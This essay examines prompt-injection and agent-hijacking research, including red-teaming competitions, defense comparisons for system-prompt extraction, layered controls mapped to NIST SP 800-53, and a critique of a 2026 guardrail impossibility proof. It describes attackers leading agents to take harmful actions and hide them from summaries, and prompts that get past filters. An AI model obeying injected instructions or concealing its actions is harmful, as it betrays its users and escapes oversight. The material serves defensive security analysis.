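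CAISI separately examined five tasks an attacker might want the agent to perform, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always be enough, so the agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

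The model is now two years old and these figures are out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% is still a useful warning. A company whose supplier reports a low attack success rate knows only how the product did against the attacks testers tried.

### Tests since mid-2025

Public competitions have since produced much larger samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) reports on a competition to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. The organizers then used the data to build a benchmark, on which the attack success rate was near 100% for all the agents tested. The 3% rate includes every participant's failed experiments, so the benchmark rate is closer to what an attacker could achieve once other people had found attacks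 that work.

CAISI helped analyze a later competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent to do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and omit it from its summary.

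Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, again about 3%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts, but still worked at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and worked at least once in every scenario. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success, which is not many for someone who can automate them.

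Real attackers would often have a harder time than the participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the participants couldn't adapt an attack over several exchanges with the same agent, as a real attacker might.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users choose a model. Two companies could apply identical controls to agents whose models differ seventeenfold in how often attacks on them succeed, and a list of controls would not show the difference unless it also set a standard for the model. NIST could set one through SA-15(01) (Quality Metrics), which is already among its samples for predictive AI.

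These models are out of date too. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, including in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the fall, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

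Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether this meant developers had solved the problem. They built 100 simulated tasks in which an attacker tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to its task, such as a health tracker when it was booking a tutor. Teams of AI agents searched for successful attacks, sharing notes and their best results. Even the most resistant models remained vulnerable to the strongest attackers, and every model's resistance fell significantly as the attackers became more capable. Three models with freely available weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, were especially vulnerable despite doing well on tests of general ability.

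The attackers' goals were harmless by design, so a model that failed this test might still have refused to do something dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues answer that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful one. They also switched off the protections that Google places outside its Gemini models. Their results therefore apply to the model alone, and a product with those protections might resist attacks better.

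All these tests used simulated or prepared settings, without an organization's own accounts, approval rules and security staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a test predicts real behavior less well when its conditions differ from those of real use. In a well-run company, a hijacked agent might lack permission to do what the attacker wanted. But it might also read thousands of documents a day from strangers, which would give attackers far more chances.

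### Defenses that have to judge language

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. SP 800-53 has no close equivalent to this training, although an organization could test the result under SA-11 (Developer Testing and Evaluation). Filters for malicious prompts resemble SI-10 (Information Input Validation), but this filtering is harder than most input checks because it depends on a text's meaning as well as its format.

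Many such defenses have failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. For most of these defenses, the developers had reported that attacks almost never worked. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

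Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared several defenses under the same conditions. They put three secrets in the hidden instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's own safety filters off. An AI attacker then made ten attempts per round to extract the secrets, learning from the replies, for up to 500 rounds:

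| Defense | Closest SP 800-53 control | Round of the first near-total leak |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | SI-10 Information Input Validation | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | None | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | None | 84 |
| Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's | None | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | None | 277 |
| Output filter | SI-15 Information Output Filtering | None in 500 rounds |

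The input filter failed first, even though it was separate from the chatbot's model. It combined fixed patterns with a second AI model that looked for attacks, and the attacker found wording that got past both. The output filter had a much simpler task. It blocked any reply that contained text from the hidden instructions, however the attacker had persuaded the chatbot to reveal them.

The team found no leaks in 15,000 attacks across repeated runs with the output filter, alone or combined with the other defenses. But they detected leaks by searching for copied text, much as the filter did, so both could have missed a secret that came out in altered form. Someone also has to specify in advance what such a filter should protect. It can recognize a password but not a paraphrase of a confidential contract, and it can't stop an agent from deleting a file. Most of the team have addresses at Swept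 AI, and the paper recommends that company's product for checking defenses.

One result from Deep and colleagues supports the defenses other than the output filter more than the paper's conclusion does. When they combined everything except that filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored only 0.1 on a scale where one secret counts for 0.3, so none counted as a leaked secret. Several defenses that fail alone may still resist attacks for much longer when combined.

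How much layered controls help depends on whether they fail in the same way. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a layered defense for government chatbots and uses NIST's concept paper to map it to SP 800-53. It warns that several of its own layers rely on understanding language, so one convincing text could get past all of those layers. Suppose three filters each miss one attack in ten. One attack in a thousand gets through if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attacks, and an assessor who only counted the filters could not tell which was the case.

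### Controls around the model

AC-06 (Least Privilege), AC-03 (Access Enforcement) and SC-39 (Process Isolation) can limit an agent even if nobody recognizes the attack. In one of its 2025 tests, CAISI had to give an agent access to a command line before it could test whether an attacker could make the agent run a malicious program. Without some way to run programs, the agent could not have run the malicious one, whatever it read. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, recommends enforcing important prohibitions, where possible, in ways that don't depend on how the agent interprets them.

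The nearest thing to a trial of an agent overlay is a simulated prototype in *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), which maps 20 SP 800-53 controls to the risks that arise when agents pass tasks to each other. In the prototype, a conventional program checks each handover against fixed rules. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has, and it can use only listed functions and return only approved types of output. The program also keeps records that let investigators trace an action back to the person who started the chain. These measures resemble AC-06, AC-03, SI-15 and AU-10 (Non-repudiation). A language model separately judges whether each new task still fits the original request.

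In a test with 516 scenarios, the combined system stopped all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms. When Patil reworded malicious tasks more cleverly, the check that judged each task's purpose caught only 3 of 23. The fixed rules still worked, but they can't detect an agent that misuses a function it has permission to use.

Patil describes the fixed rules as design guarantees that depend on correct software, and he assumes that attackers can't take over the program that enforces them. Agencies also make mistakes when they set permissions. A simulation with the right permissions can't show how often busy administrators would give an agent too much access, or how much useful work the agent would fail to do if they gave it too little.

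Logging (AU-02) alone can't stop an attack. Most agents keep a history of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Automated monitoring under SI-04(02) might do better, for example by alerting staff when an email assistant writes to an unknown address for the first time. None of these experiments measured how quickly a security team would notice an attack or recover from it.

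To test a whole overlay, researchers could give the same agent to two similar teams, one using only the moderate baseline and the other using the baseline plus the overlay. The same attackers would then attack both. The researchers would need to count the harmful actions the agents completed, since an agent might follow an attacker's instruction but have the action blocked by the system. They would also need to measure how much ordinary work each agent could still do.

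### The mathematical result of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system within its operator's policy. According to the announcement, "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts." Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof alone, also presented the overlay project and is lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy.

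In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a computer could list the rules. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

The theorem starts with a policy that blocks a set of unacceptable prompts. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 only if T is true and it can verify p. Vassilev proves that for any checker there is a true statement T, concerning an unacceptable prompt, for which

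C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

T is true, but the checker will never accept a proof of it. Vassilev assumes that prompts can be any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that the system makes its decisions by computation. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a number n. For an unacceptable prompt x, let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is more than n bits long.
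2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T must therefore be true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
4. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is large enough, the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
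5. If the program ever output x, a short program would have produced a prompt that only long programs can produce. This is a contradiction, so the search never finds a proof, although T is true for infinitely many prompts.

For example, it takes about 20 bits to write the number one million. If the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits, a program of about 50,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits.

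The theorem limits what a checker can prove about the length of programs that output a given prompt. It doesn't address whether that prompt would get past a guardrail, so it doesn't by itself support Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The theorem would still apply to a guardrail that blocked every prompt, which would be useless but impossible to evade.

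Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. The limit makes the number of prompts finite, so short programs may be able to output all the unacceptable ones, which would make T false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove T as satisfying the theorem, but a reliable checker should not be able to prove a false statement.

Vassilev's practical argument is more convincing. Nobody can test every prompt, even with a length limit. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Language is also ambiguous. In his example, a historian, a cryptography student or a thief could ask to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use. Together with the attack tests, this argument gives good reason to expect that attackers will keep finding prompts that a fixed set of language filters misses.

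Not every control on a fixed list will necessarily fail. Vassilev defines guardrails broadly enough to include access rules and approval procedures, some of which don't depend on understanding a prompt. If a recruitment agent's account has no access to the payroll database, a cleverly worded résumé can't grant it access. An attacker would need another account with access or a flaw in the software that enforces the limit. The agent could still misuse the access it does have.

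The theorem also gives no success rate, so an organization can't learn from it whether attackers will succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten million. Its proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works. NIST recommends that organizations use red teams to look for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. That may become harder if capable AI agents can search for attacks, as they did in Google DeepMind's tests.

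### The risk of false assurance

A published list of controls could make an organization feel safer than it is. A company might adopt every control in the agent overlay, pass an assessment, and treat that as reason enough to let its agent handle payments. NIST's name could add to the problem, since managers may trust its list more than one from a security vendor.

The hijacking tests give this objection some support. An assessor who used only the older attacks in 2025 would have greatly underestimated how easily new ones could hijack the agent. A control can also remain in place, exactly as the security plan describes, after attackers have learned to get around it.

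Defenders of the list can reply that many controls, such as least privilege, limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. *AI Security Is Never Finished*, a blog post by the security company Check Point about Vassilev's proof, likewise argues that guardrails are still worthwhile but permanent assurance is the wrong goal.

SP 800-53 also requires organizations to keep assessing their controls and respond to what they find, under CA-07 (Continuous Monitoring), which is in all three security baselines. Pillitteri and Vassilev assume that users of the overlays already have a process for this. In the outline, NIST proposes including both CA-07 and CA-08 (Penetration Testing) in the predictive overlay.

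This answers the charge that SP 800-53 treats security as a one-time task, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look for new attacks on the model. CA-07 lets each organization choose what to measure. One company could check every month that its prompt filter is running and its accounts have the right permissions, while another could have a red team attack its agent every month and record how often it succeeds. Both could meet the requirement, but the first might never discover that its filter no longer stops attacks. CA-08 comes closer to requiring such tests, but only the high-impact security baseline includes it, and it also lets each organization set the frequency.

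NIST hasn't yet tailored either control, but it could fill in their blanks using what CAISI learned in 2025. For an agent, the overlay could call for tests with attacks written for that system, several attempts at each attack, and separate results for each harmful action. It could also require new tests whenever the supplier changes the model. The requirement to keep testing could then stay the same as attacks change.
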